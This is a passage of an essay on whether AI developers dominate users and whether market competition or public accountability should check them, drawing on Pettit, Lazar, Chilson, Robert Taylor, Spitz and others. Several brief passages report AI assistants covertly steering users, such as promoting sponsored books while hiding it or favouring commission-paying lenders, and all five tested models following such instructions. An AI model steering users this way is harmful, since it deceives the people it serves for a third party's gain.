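A baker in a town with twenty bakeries can raise his prices or stop making rye bread whenever he likes. But if he refuses to serve a customer, she can buy a loaf two streets away, so he has almost no capacity to interfere with her choice and she has no reason to flatter him. Some republicans conclude that competition can remove domination altogether. Competition protects the customer here because she can taste when the bread gets worse and another baker will serve her. If all twenty refused her because of her religion, she would need legal protection.

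Suppose a developer's settings are excellent, but it can change them at any time without notice. A small charity has built its whole service around the developer's assistant, which it uses to write appeals for people who have lost their welfare benefits. The assistant is thorough and never refuses a proper request. Next week the developer could decide that the assistant should give no legal help, or should go easier on government departments. The charity might learn of the second change only when its appeals began to fail. All of Pettit's conditions hold to some degree, although nothing bad has happened.

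The comparison between a firm and a master is imperfect, because few users feel any need to flatter a firm that sets rules for millions of people and does not know them individually. It fits better when a firm can single somebody out. *Digital Domination* (Aytac 2022), an earlier article with the same title as Hamilton's, applies Pettit's theory to social media companies. In 2020 Twitter suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston non-profit, after it posted support for the Black Lives Matter movement. Aytac considers it irrelevant whether such decisions are morally right, since the user's political speech depends on the company's discretion either way.

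A defender of the developer could say that the charity had no assistant like this before, so the firm has only added to its options. Aytac answers a similar defence of social media with the example of a creditor. A loan widens the borrower's choices when she takes it out, but the lender may later use the debt to control her. This reply works against the developer only to the extent that the charity comes to depend on the assistant. A borrower still owes the money if she stops dealing with the lender, whereas a charity that has kept its caseworkers can go back to writing appeals by hand. A charity that has let its caseworkers go is closer to the borrower's position.

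In the last case, two assistants give identical answers to every question and differ only in accountability. A company can change the first assistant's rules as it pleases, while an accountable body can revise the second's. At three in the morning, a carer asks each for the maximum safe dose of her father's painkiller, and each tells her to ring a doctor. If she writes to the company about the first assistant, it may ignore her, but if she asks the accountable body to revise the second assistant's rule, it has to answer her with reasons.

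The body may keep the rule because other people would misuse the information. The carer then loses, but under a procedure that gave her interests the same weight as anyone else's. Pettit's "tough-luck test" for governments fits this case well. Under the test, people who dislike a decision should be able to put it down to bad luck, without having to suspect that somebody hostile or indifferent to them was in charge. The carer can do this with the second assistant but not with the first.

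The importance of this difference depends on whether the two assistants could ever behave differently. In practice they could, which makes the second safer because somebody can make the firm correct it. If they were certain to stay identical, the second would lose that advantage and differ only in the standing it gives the carer. People who feel that she still lacks something with the first assistant agree with Pettit. Others will value accountability only as insurance, and they can reasonably ask about its drawbacks, since a body that takes two years to revise a harmful rule may do worse than a company that changes it overnight.

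Putting a public body in charge is also not enough on Pettit's view. If a minister could rewrite the assistant's rules on a whim, the carer would depend on the minister's goodwill instead of the firm's. Pettit requires citizens to share control over officials equally, through elections, courts and other ways to challenge decisions.

### Why a well-run firm may still lack legitimacy

Pettit's objection to unaccountable power concerns freedom. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, raises a separate objection about who is entitled to set an AI system's goals. Abiri argues that even a perfectly benevolent system could cause a political crisis if the people living under it did not accept its maker's right to choose those goals. The main evidence is that social media gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public still questioned why a handful of firms should set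 the rules.

Some firms have responded by copying courts. Meta's Oversight Board has a charter, publishes reasoned opinions and hopes to set precedents. Abiri accepts that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary. But they can justify only how Meta moderates posts, and a user who has had a fair hearing may still wonder why Meta wrote the rule in the first place. Aytac adds that the board's existence and work depend on the goodwill of Meta's executives.

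Claude's constitution cannot justify Anthropic's authority to write it. Abiri proposes that the public write the most important rules, through institutions people already accept as lawmakers.

Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, in which power is legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe that its holder exercises it rightfully. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, object that such beliefs can be wrong. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. People also tend to stop questioning an institution once they rely on it every day, a particular risk with AI.

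A study Abiri cites strengthens this objection. Fu, Xu and Zhang found that legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made Chinese respondents see policies as more legitimate, even the censorship of online speech. Public belief that an arrangement is legitimate therefore helps predict whether people will put up with it, but is a poor test of whether they should. Abiri's distinction between working well and having the right to decide does not depend on what the public believes.

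### Lazar's publicity requirement

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar proposes a standard that depends less on what people believe. Power should serve good ends, but its holder must also follow proper procedures and have the right to hold it. For Lazar, that right comes from the authorisation of the people subject to the power. Power puts some people above others, and authorisation restores their equality because the people below can limit that power and take it back.

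They can do this only if they know what is going on. Lazar therefore adds a publicity requirement: any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to determine whether the powerful are following proper procedures and have proper authority. He imagines a town that secretly uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up somebody else's rubbish. The town did appoint her, but she cannot prove it, and Lazar doubts that her order gives you any reason to obey.

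To meet this requirement, the powerful must be able to explain their decisions both to the individuals affected and to the community they govern. An explanation should cover which rules the system applies, what data its makers used, who made the important choices and whether a trivial change would have produced a different result. Lazar's example is Robodebt, an automated system that sent Australians thousands of notices demanding repayment of welfare benefits. A lawsuit revealed that the system averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied.

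AI developers only partly meet this standard, because their published rulebooks do not reveal fragile behavior that an explanation should cover, such as a shopping agent's preference for the top row.

A general account of how the system makes decisions is often enough to meet the requirement, and Lazar does not expect an explanation of every output. Where publishing the account would help people cheat, as with a search engine's ranking, the firm could explain itself in confidence to the public's representatives, as armed forces can for secret decisions.

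Lazar also asks less of ordinary businesses than of governments. Governments act in the public's name, but most companies only operate with the public's permission and may not have to meet his procedural standards at all. Some firms fall in between because they do a government's work, such as platforms that enforce copyright law. By this reasoning, a developer whose model decides welfare claims should answer to the public almost as fully as a ministry would, and far more fully than a developer whose model suggests recipes.

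### Whether the standard would condemn every seller

Landlords, newspapers and plumbers all have discretion over what they offer, and if that alone counted as domination, the concept would be useless for singling out AI firms. Pettit avoids this result by focusing on basic liberties and on imbalances of power that give people reason for fear. His theory is compatible with a good deal of inequality. For example, everybody should be free to travel around the country, even though only some people can afford a private plane.

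*Freedom as non-domination and antitrust policies* questions whether even monopolies clearly dominate anyone in Pettit's sense. If that doubt is justified, a large market share is not enough to show that an AI developer dominates anyone.

The case against a firm's unaccountable power depends on whether people rely on the firm for choices that matter. Pettit leaves each society to draw up its own list of basic liberties and expects the list to change with technology. An AI assistant that is a convenience today could become something people need to work or deal with officials, and its developer's discretion would then be harder to defend.

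### Whether ordinary law already removes impunity

A developer that deceives customers or discriminates against them can end up in court, so it does not act with complete impunity. Pettit would agree that this matters, since his list of protections against private domination includes criminal law, claims for negligence or breach of contract, consumer law and class actions. Republicans and defenders of the market therefore disagree mostly about how much such laws protect people.

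Aytac gives two reasons to think legal regulation is not enough. Laws often use vague terms such as "hate speech" and leave companies to interpret them, and heavy penalties for missing illegal posts encourage companies to delete lawful ones. Technology also changes faster than legislation. In addition, firms remain free to do whatever the law does not forbid. A developer that secretly takes money to recommend a bad loan may well break consumer law, but one that makes its assistant more reluctant to criticise employers probably breaks no law, although it could affect what millions of people write.

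Stone and Mittelstadt point out that existing law may already authorise many deployers. Legislatures have given employers the power to hire and insurers the power to set premiums, and neither necessarily needs new permission to use software. The new relationship is with the outside developer. For instance, American courts have used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, to help decide whom to detain before trial. This gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over decisions that had belonged to the state.

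A retail chain's right to choose its staff does not obviously extend to the firm that built its ranking model. But employers have long bought aptitude tests from outside publishers, and few people think each test needs a legislature's approval. Any case for requiring fresh authorisation must rest on how much the developer decides and how many applicants it affects.

### Whether theories about the state fit automated decisions

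Philosophers developed most theories of legitimacy to explain why a state may rule its citizens. Stone and Mittelstadt examine three of them and find that two fit automated decisions badly.

Consent has to be informed and voluntary. People often do not know that a system is judging them, and a defendant cannot choose a court that does not use risk-assessment software. Poorer people have fewer alternatives, so they are more likely to face systems they never really agreed to. Stone and Mittelstadt think consent can work at best for low-stakes uses. Lazar adds that when one person agrees to share data, firms can use it to draw inferences about others who never agreed.

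Public reason, a theory associated with the philosopher John Rawls, requires those in power to justify the basic rules of society on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept. This may work for principles such as equal political rights, but it helps much less in deciding how many harmless defendants a court should detain to avoid releasing one who will reoffend, because reasonable people weigh those errors differently.

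Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which aims to give citizens equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Citizens would not have to vote on technical details. Legislatures already license insurers and forbid some kinds of discrimination without setting individual premiums, and they could regulate automated systems in the same way. Real democracies fall well short of equal influence, so their authorisation is also imperfect, but Stone and Mittelstadt think it still confers some legitimacy.

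*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that standards designed for human rulers apply with less force to algorithms, which do not seem to have a ruler's obligations to the public. Hamilton reports a related argument by Sparks and Jayaram that automation could even reduce domination, because software has no will of its own and no hunger or bad moods to make its judgments harsher. But they add that citizens must have equal influence over the officials who run the system, or it may simply carry out its creators' will. The transfer argument always involves a company behind the software, and the company does have obligations.

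### Whether people care more about results

Most people who use an AI assistant probably want good answers and give little thought to who authorised its rules. Abiri cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler in which people were more willing to accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, when the authorities explained them, listened and seemed neutral. This is evidence that people care about more than outcomes. But a company could do all three without any public control, so the research is weak evidence that people care about who authorised the rules.

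Good results, even popular ones, do not by themselves give anyone the right to decide. Stone and Mittelstadt use the example of a friend whose money you would manage far better than she does. Your skill would not entitle you to take over her accounts. The example is persuasive when applied to job applicants, who never asked the developer to judge them, but less persuasive when applied to someone who chose an assistant and can stop using it. She is more like a friend who has hired you as her adviser.

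Good results can justify using power that nobody authorised. Stone and Mittelstadt note that South Africa's apartheid government was plainly illegitimate, yet it was right to enforce the law against murder. Similarly, a developer may be right to withhold a dangerous model even if nobody gave it the authority to decide for everyone. But this does not give it a general right to make such decisions.

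Medicine provides the best case for putting results first. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. Lazar accepts this but gives three reasons why medicine is special: trials can measure whether the treatment works, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. A developer's interests may differ from its users', and there is often no agreed measure of a good answer to a political question or a fair ranking of applicants.

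Even someone who cares only about results therefore needs outsiders who can inspect an AI system and have its faults corrected. This supports the public's powers to know and to correct, but gives much less support to requiring advance public approval for a system that independent tests have already found to work well.

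## The case that markets and consumer choice are a sufficient check

If outsiders must be able to find an AI system's faults and have them corrected, customers are an obvious choice. A firm that serves them badly loses them to a rival, often before a regulator has heard of the problem. Economists use the term consumer sovereignty for the idea that buyers' choices should direct what firms produce and, in a competitive market, do. A baker makes more rye bread when it sells out early, without anyone ordering him to. Similarly, a developer sets its chatbot's defaults by guessing what users want, and users correct the guess by staying or leaving.

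### Who already holds AI firms to account

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, asked the public how to make AI firms accountable. Chilson and Rinehart (2023), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, objected that the agency had overlooked the accountability that customers, investors, reputation, general law and social norms already provide. Suppose a chatbot begins to recommend bad loans. Even without a special law on AI, some customers cancel, reviewers warn others, investors worry about lost sales, a consumer-protection agency can sue, and the firm's own engineers may be ashamed to work there.

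Chilson and Rinehart accept that markets sometimes fail. Buyers may know much less than the seller about an AI service, and a system's decisions may harm people who are not its customers. But they regard such failures as exceptional and often temporary, because an entrepreneur can make money by fixing them. If employers cannot judge a hiring tool, someone can sell them a certification service. In a shorter version of the argument, written for Fox News, Chilson compares such services to the UL safety marks on household electrical goods and to Yelp's restaurant ratings.

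Proponents of this view argue that even a lasting market failure does not by itself justify regulation. A government must also show that its remedy would work, that the benefits would exceed the costs, and that the remedy would not weaken the pressure customers already exert. Chilson and Rinehart cite an experiment in which simpler privacy notices made no significant difference to what people understood or were willing to share. They also warn that established firms may shape the rules to keep rivals out, a problem known as regulatory capture, and that firms may focus on satisfying auditors instead of improving their products.

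Two years later, Chilson's testimony to Congress, *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (Chilson, 2025), added evidence that AI firms compete hard. Eleven developers had built models as good as GPT-4 by the end of 2024, and the price of access kept falling. The lead was still changing hands in November 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used ranking, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (PYMNTS, 2026). Chilson thinks overregulation is the biggest threat to this competition, since small firms can least afford the cost of compliance.

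Chilson's two documents are not fully consistent. In 2023 he counted general law among the checks on AI firms. In 2025 he asked Congress to limit the liability of general-purpose developers when other people misuse their models, and to override restrictive state laws on AI. The liability limit may be sensible, since a carmaker is not liable when a bank robber escapes in one of its cars. But it would remove some of the legal pressure that the 2023 argument relied on, so more of the pressure on firms would have to come from customers.

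### Exit and voice

The terms exit and voice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit includes giving up a product or switching to a rival, and voice includes complaining, protesting and taking part in a firm's decisions. Hirschman thought other economists trusted exit too much. Milton Friedman, for example, had proposed vouchers that would let parents move their children out of bad schools, and had called withdrawal the "direct" way to express a low opinion of a school. Hirschman replied that a person with less training in economics might think the direct way to express an opinion was to express it.

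A firm learns less when customers leave (exit) than when they complain (voice). When 1,000 people cancel their chatbot subscriptions, the firm can count the cancellations but has to guess whether the price, the chatbot's refusals or a rival's new model caused them. A complaint gives a reason, but the firm can ignore it.

The possibility of leaving can also make complaints more effective. In *Exit Left*, Robert Taylor (2017) points out that powerful people listen more carefully to someone who can credibly threaten to leave, and that she may then never need to. But the people most able to complain are often the first to leave. Hirschman's example was richer American families who moved their children to private schools, which left the public schools without the parents most likely to demand improvements. Taylor thinks that making exit easier may harm the most vulnerable people at first, as confident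 people leave, and help them later, once they can leave too. His remedy is to give vulnerable people the means to leave.

### Robert Taylor's argument that competition restrains power

Robert Taylor, a political theorist at the University of California, Davis, accepts Pettit's conditions for domination but thinks republicans should be far more enthusiastic about markets. His *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013) begins with a labor market that had almost no competition. For decades, the Anaconda Copper Mining Company was nearly the only employer in Butte, Montana. A worker with only one possible employer has to accept low pay, arbitrary differences in pay and sometimes physical abuse. Even a generous wage would be a kind of charity that the company could withdraw.

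When many employers compete for workers who can move freely, no employer can underpay them at will, because one who pays less than the going rate loses his staff. Likewise, a seller who overcharges loses his customers. Competition therefore restrains arbitrary power, and in the limiting case of perfect competition it removes that power entirely. Adam Smith made a similar observation about tradesmen, who served a hundred or a thousand customers and so did not depend absolutely on any one of them.

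*Exit Left* extends the idea to services that people use to control themselves. Pettit imagines a drinker who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard, to be returned only at 24 hours' notice. The friend does not dominate the drinker by refusing to hand over the key sooner, because he is following the drinker's own instructions. Robert Taylor replies that if many firms sold key-keeping at different prices and levels of strictness, the drinker would hardly need to give instructions. He could choose a firm that suited him and drop it if it gave in too easily. Someone choosing between a strict AI assistant and a permissive one is in much the same position.

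Perfect competition does not arise by itself, and Robert Taylor wants the state to bring markets closer to it. He thinks it should break up cartels, tell workers about their rights and about other jobs, help them pay to move, and give everyone a basic income so that they can refuse a bad employer. He warns against adopting only some of these policies. Weakening unions without preventing collusion among employers, for instance, could leave workers more exposed. Applied to AI, his argument would call for strict competition law, reliable information about each model and help for people who cannot afford to switch, rather than leaving AI firms alone.

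Firms keep some discretion even in a competitive market, but Robert Taylor argues that this need not be domination, using the example of a sushi restaurant. A diner who orders *omakase* lets the chef decide what she eats. She expects to enjoy the meal, could easily eat elsewhere, and knows the limits of the chef's discretion, which would not allow him to serve a burrito, for example. A user who asks an AI assistant to "find me a good loan" also hands over a choice within limits. But the user may never find out which loans the assistant passed over, which makes its choice harder to judge than a meal.

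Robert Taylor concedes that no real market is perfectly competitive. He answers that no real country fully achieves the rule of law either, yet people still use it as a standard and try to get closer to it. This is a fair defense of an ideal, but it cannot show that today's AI market is competitive enough to make other oversight unnecessary.

### One purchase and one vote

Defenders of the market also compare buying with voting. A woman who dislikes her chatbot's refusals can switch to another within minutes, whatever other people prefer, but her vote for a party that promises to regulate refusals will almost never decide the election. Even if a million other voters each tossed a fair coin to choose between two parties, the chance of a tie for her to break would be about 1 in 1,250. If each of them had a 51% chance of voting for the same party, it would be practically zero. She also has more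 reason to study chatbots than party programmes, since she will use the chatbot she picks.

But switching, unlike winning a vote, leaves the first chatbot's rules in place for everybody else. Her departure has about as little influence on those rules as her ballot has on an election. The freedom to switch does not help a job applicant if an employer has chosen the system that ranks her. The comparison therefore favours the market mainly for products that people choose for themselves and whose effects fall on them. Many customers have to leave before a firm changes its behaviour towards everybody, and the number depends on how much the firm gains by behaving badly.

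### When losing customers deters a firm

Suppose a developer earns *m* dollars a month from each user. It is considering a harmful change, such as steering borrowers towards lenders that pay it commission. The change would add *g* dollars for each user who stays and drive away a share *s* of users. With *N* users, the developer earns *N* × *m* before the change and *N* × (1 − *s*) × (*m* + *g*) after it. The change loses money if

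(1 − *s*)(*m* + *g*) < *m*

which is the same as

*s* > *g* / (*m* + *g*)

If the developer earns $10 per user and the change adds $2, the change raises total earnings as long as fewer than 2/12, or 16.7%, of users leave. With 100 users, the developer earns $1,000 before the change. Afterward it earns $1,008 if 16 users leave and $996 if 17 leave.

Before users leave over a harmful change, they have to notice it, mind it and be able to switch. So *s* is the share of users who notice, times the share of those who mind, times the share of those who can switch. These are invented percentages, except for the 15% in the last row:

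| Notice | Mind | Can switch | Share who leave | Earnings per 100 original users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | $1,050 |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% | $960 |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 15% | $1,020 |

If half of people notice the change, half of those are angry, and half of those can switch, too few leave to make the change unprofitable for the developer. Raising the share who can switch to 80% makes it unprofitable, which supports Robert Taylor's advice to help people leave. However, the share who leave can never exceed the smallest of the three factors. In the last row, everyone who notices is angry and free to leave, but the change is still profitable.

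The formula can also include Chilson and Rinehart's other sources of pressure. If the developer expects fines, bad publicity and nervous investors to cost it *p* dollars per original user, the threshold falls to (*g* − *p*)/(*m* + *g*). When *p* is 50 cents, the threshold is exactly 12.5%, the share who leave in the first row, so any higher penalty would make the change unprofitable. A 5% chance of a fine of $10 per user would cost the developer that much on average. Modest legal penalties can therefore make up for weak competition, provided someone detects the offence.

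Losing users slowly can also make the change unprofitable. If 3% of users leave each month, fewer than 84% remain after six months, and the developer then earns slightly less each month than it did before the change. A patient firm would foresee this and leave its settings alone, but a firm that badly needs cash this quarter might make the change anyway.

### What users can notice

The 15% in the table is the share of readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment who reported any bias when a chatbot promoted sponsored books and hid that it was doing so. Reporting bias in a survey is not quite the same as noticing a harmful change, and real users have months to become suspicious and can learn from others. A journalist or researcher who exposes a hidden instruction can inform millions of people in a day, as happened with Grok's. The market view therefore does not depend on every user being vigilant,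 but it does depend on outsiders who can see enough to detect and report problems.

What outsiders can see varies greatly between developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products. Several questions cover disclosures that would help outsiders spot a harmful change, such as a log of changes to the model, the default system prompt, and whether customers receive a compressed version, which is cheaper to run.

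The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Harder questions may explain part of the fall since 2024, because the researchers replaced many of the old ones and raised the standard for others. But some companies had also stopped disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, one of the three most open companies, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

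*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic information about their models, such as size and design. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (Partnership on AI, 2026), a review of 13 organisations, found uneven progress in public reporting and a tendency to share more information privately. Private reports do not help customers decide whether to leave, although they may help a regulator.

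The results give defenders of the market some support. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than those that serve consumers. They scored about five times as many points for openness about the data, labour and computing power behind their models. This is probably because a large business customer is worth a lot of money and employs people who ask awkward questions before signing. Sellers seem to provide information when buyers demand it and are able to turn down the deal.

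Ordinary users do not have that bargaining power. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. On many subjects, the researchers do not expect market forces to make companies more open.

Chilson could fairly reply that few consumers would read a change log. The experiment he and Rinehart cite suggests that forcing firms to publish more would not change how ordinary buyers behave. But journalists, certifiers and rival firms would read the log, and his own argument relies on them to warn everybody else. Certifiers also need to know when a model has changed if they are to keep vouching for it.

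### Whether users can tell that they are worse off

Even a user who knows that a system has changed may not know whether the change is bad for her. She can tell when a chatbot becomes slower or starts refusing ordinary requests, but she can't easily tell whether its medical advice has become less accurate or the loans it chooses less favourable without already knowing the right answer. People have the same trouble judging doctors and car mechanics, which is why most countries do not rely on patients' choices alone to ensure the quality of doctors.

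Public rankings solve part of the problem by showing people who could never test a model themselves which one does best on hard questions, and developers compete fiercely for the top place. But no company in the transparency index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. A model trained on some of the test questions may score higher than its ability warrants. Rankings of general ability also do not show whether a model favours a particular lender. Competition therefore probably improves price, speed and measured ability more than it protects users from steering.

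### Habit and rivals that behave alike

People often stay with a product out of habit, but attentive customers can protect them. A shop that cannot tell who compares prices has to offer everybody a price that careful shoppers will accept. This protection disappears if the firm can tell its customers apart. Robert Taylor describes how a dominant employer might pay less to the groups of workers least likely to leave. A chatbot's developer may have a long record of each user's conversations, and could similarly offer worse terms to the users least likely to leave.

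Suppose 40 of a developer's 100 users are attentive and 60 are habitual, and a harmful change would drive away 18 of the attentive users and 3 of the habitual ones. If the developer makes the change for everyone, 21 users leave and its earnings fall from $1,000 to $948. If it makes the change only for the habitual users, 3 leave and its earnings rise to $1,084. The users are equally willing to leave in both cases, but they deter the developer only from making the change for everyone.

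Leaving also achieves little if every rival behaves the same way. All five models in the book experiment followed instructions to steer readers, so a reader who objected would have gained nothing by switching between them. Competition can even make firms less cautious, if each fears that caution will lose it customers. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Iowa Public Radio, July 2026) reports on an independent review which found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

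Defenders of the market answer that when competing AI systems share a fault, a firm has a chance to profit by avoiding it. If users dislike being steered toward products that earn the developer a commission, another developer can advertise an assistant that takes no commissions. This argument is plausible if users can check the promise. Otherwise, a dishonest firm can make the same promise and break it, and an honest firm gains little from keeping its word.

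Users can also switch to open-weight models. Mozilla (2026), in *The State of Open Source AI*, put the best open model three points behind the best closed one on a leading index, at 60% of the price. A user who runs an open model on her own computer doesn't have to worry that somebody else will change it without notice. The model may still carry a slant from its training, and none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with full details of its training data. But anybody can download a model and test that copy for as long as they like.

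### Unequal money and equal votes

An election gives every citizen one vote, while a firm responds most to the customers who bring in the most money. To a developer, a company that pays $20,000 a month matters as much as 1,000 people who pay $20 each. Free users matter least. If a developer earns $1 from each free user and a harmful change would raise that to $3, the change would lose money only if more than two-thirds of those users left. Consumer sovereignty therefore gives poorer people less say over a system's rules, even if they depend on it more.

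Robert Taylor would reduce inequality in buying power by giving poorer people a basic income or grants. This would help, although no foreseeable basic income would make a chatbot user as valuable a customer as a large company. Defenders of the market can add that political influence is also unequal, since organised industries often get more from a legislature than scattered voters do. Markets also serve some minorities better than elections do. If 5% of users want a chatbot with unusual rules, a small firm may build one for them, whereas a group with 5% of the vote rarely wins anything.

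Minorities without much money are in a harder position. Mozilla notes that te reo Māori, the language of New Zealand's indigenous people, has almost no commercial market. A broadcaster in the far north of the country still built speech models for the language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Defenders of the market can point out that the broadcaster didn't need a regulator's permission, though critics can reply that buyers' spending would not have produced the models.

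### Spitz's critique of market republicanism

Jean-Fabien Spitz's *Les impasses du républicanisme de marché* (2017) attacks the whole project of Robert Taylor's *Exit Left*. Spitz, a philosopher at the Sorbonne, first accuses Taylor of misreading Hirschman, who thought organisations worked best when their members could leave but felt enough loyalty to complain before leaving. Spitz argues that if leaving is effortless, people will leave at the first sign of trouble and nobody will stay to put things right. Taylor replies that exit silences people only when a privileged few can use it, and that everybody's complaints gain force once everybody can leave.

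They may both be right about different products. If a recipe app gets worse, its users lose little by abandoning it, and nobody has a duty to improve it. But if most of a country's schools come to use the same AI tutor, a parent who moves her child to another tutor helps only that child, while a parent who stays and objects may get the tutor corrected for all the pupils.

Spitz's second objection is that what people prefer now may not be in their interests. People often work out their interests by arguing with others, learning new facts and finding terms that others can accept. A market only adds up the preferences they already have. Millions of people might enjoy a chatbot that flatters them but decide, after a public debate, that they would rather it did not. Defenders of markets can reply that people also learn by trying products, and that a public debate may end with the majority's taste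 imposed on everyone. This reply seems strong for a chatbot's tone, since different users can have different settings. It is weaker for rules that must be the same for everybody, such as whether a model will help someone find a stranger's address.

Spitz also denies that public and private power are the same in kind. Robert Taylor worries that officials with enough power to restrain firms will themselves come to dominate citizens, so he weighs the domination the state would prevent against the domination it would add. Spitz answers that a firm's power depends on a private will, while a public authority acts under laws that citizens can contest and change. On this view, an official who follows such laws does not dominate anyone, so there is no added domination to weigh.

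This holds for officials who follow the law, but many have wide discretion, and some abuse it. Robert Taylor admits that even his own policies have this problem, because somebody must choose which cartels to prosecute. He concludes that republicans with the same ideals will reasonably disagree about how large the state should be, which is a more modest position than the claim that markets are enough.

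Spitz's last objection concerns the workplace. Large firms are efficient partly because managers can give orders without negotiating each one. If workers could leave without losing anything, he asks, who would obey? Robert Taylor would say that people obey reasonable orders in return for good pay. But Spitz's point exposes a gap in consumer sovereignty. An employee whose manager chooses the office's AI system cannot switch to another without changing jobs, and her employer may be happy with settings she dislikes.

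### Conservative critics of leaving AI to the market

Some of the opposition comes from the political right. In *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026), an essay for the Washington Examiner, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that firms pursuing profit will not reliably protect competition, privacy, transparency or civil liberties. He argues that markets have always depended on rules, including competition law, consumer protection and basic safeguards for children. He says that 42% of children use AI chatbots for companionship. Consumer choice is a weak check in such cases, because children are bad at judging these products and may not want to stop using them even when they cause harm.

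Thayer asks for specific rules on transparency, accountability and fair access rather than heavy regulation. Chilson and Rinehart also accept that a proven market failure can justify a rule. They differ from Thayer mostly over the burden of proof. They want the government to show that a failure exists, or at least likely exists, before it acts. Thayer thinks governments waited too long with social media, and that by the time they had proof, the companies were too entrenched and much of the harm was nearly irreversible.

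Chilson has good reason to fear hasty rules. He counted more than 900 state bills on AI in the first months of 2025, and a small developer could not easily comply with dozens of conflicting laws. But he wants governments to have evidence of a failure before they go any further, and that evidence is hard to get when it lies in settings that only the developer can see. A narrow duty to record changes to a model and let independent testers examine it would produce that evidence, and would cost much less than rules about what the model may say.

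## Whether users of advanced AI can leave, and what their protests achieved

Users who dislike a change to an AI system can punish the developer by leaving, but only if another firm offers something about as good and switching is less trouble than putting up with the change. Otherwise they can only complain. Users have organised several protests against AI firms since 2025, and the results give some idea of what complaints achieve when nobody can force the firm to act on them.

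### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the market is a natural monopoly when, however Q is split into Q₁ and Q₂,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Railways are the usual example. A second line between two towns costs about as much to build as the first and competes for the same passengers.

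In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) expect only one or a few large models to survive for each kind of use, such as writing text or generating images. They argue that training a leading model is very expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the firm with the most users has the lowest average cost. They also argue that the first firm in a market sees customers' questions before its rivals do, which helps it improve its answers and attract more customers.

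They worry even more about the chips and data centres that models run on. By their figures, Nvidia had between 80% and 95% of the market for the graphics chips used in AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made those chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, sold the machines needed to make the smallest ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing, the rental of computers in large data centres. A firm that controls one of these markets can favour its own models or charge rival developers more.

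Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs are large in dollars but small compared with the market. GPT-4 cost about $100 million to train, and they cite speculation that GPT-5 cost around $1 billion. They put the cost of answering ChatGPT users' questions at perhaps $5 billion and OpenAI's revenue for 2025 at more than $10 billion.

With those figures, one firm could serve the market for $6 billion and two could serve it for $7 billion, assuming that the cost per answer stays the same however many a firm gives. One firm would be cheaper, so the market would meet the strict definition of a natural monopoly. But a second firm could easily survive, because if the two shared the market equally, each would take in $5 billion and spend $3.5 billion. At the same prices, up to five equal firms could break even, or only two if training cost $2.5 billion.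 Goldstein and Salib's figures therefore support the claim that several firms can compete, provided training costs do not grow much faster than revenue.

They put more weight on what they call fast-following, in which a rival matches the leader's model some months later at far lower cost. The cost of training a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, by an estimate they cite from researchers at Epoch AI. After *t* months, then,

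cost = original cost × (1/2)^(*t*/8)

This predicts that a model as good as GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, would cost about $16 million to train by December 2024. That month the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, a better model trained for just over $5 million. That figure excludes the cost of earlier research, but other firms could then copy the method.

Fast-following would work even if training methods stopped improving. Doubling a model's performance takes hundreds or thousands of times more computing power, so a rival with a small fraction of the leader's budget can build a model almost as good. The leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no cheaper model can yet do. Goldstein and Salib compare this to a railway age when the cost of laying track halved every eight months.

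They also think users' data has become less important. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a hard problem many times and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. This requires well-designed problems whose answers a computer can check, and customers' conversations contribute little. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* adds that developers can buy or license data, and that a chatbot, unlike a social network, does not become more valuable to its users as others join.

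The argument about data may not hold for long. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service, may pull ahead by training directly on users' feedback. If that works well, the firm with the most users would again have an advantage that rivals could not buy.

### How close the rivals were in late 2026

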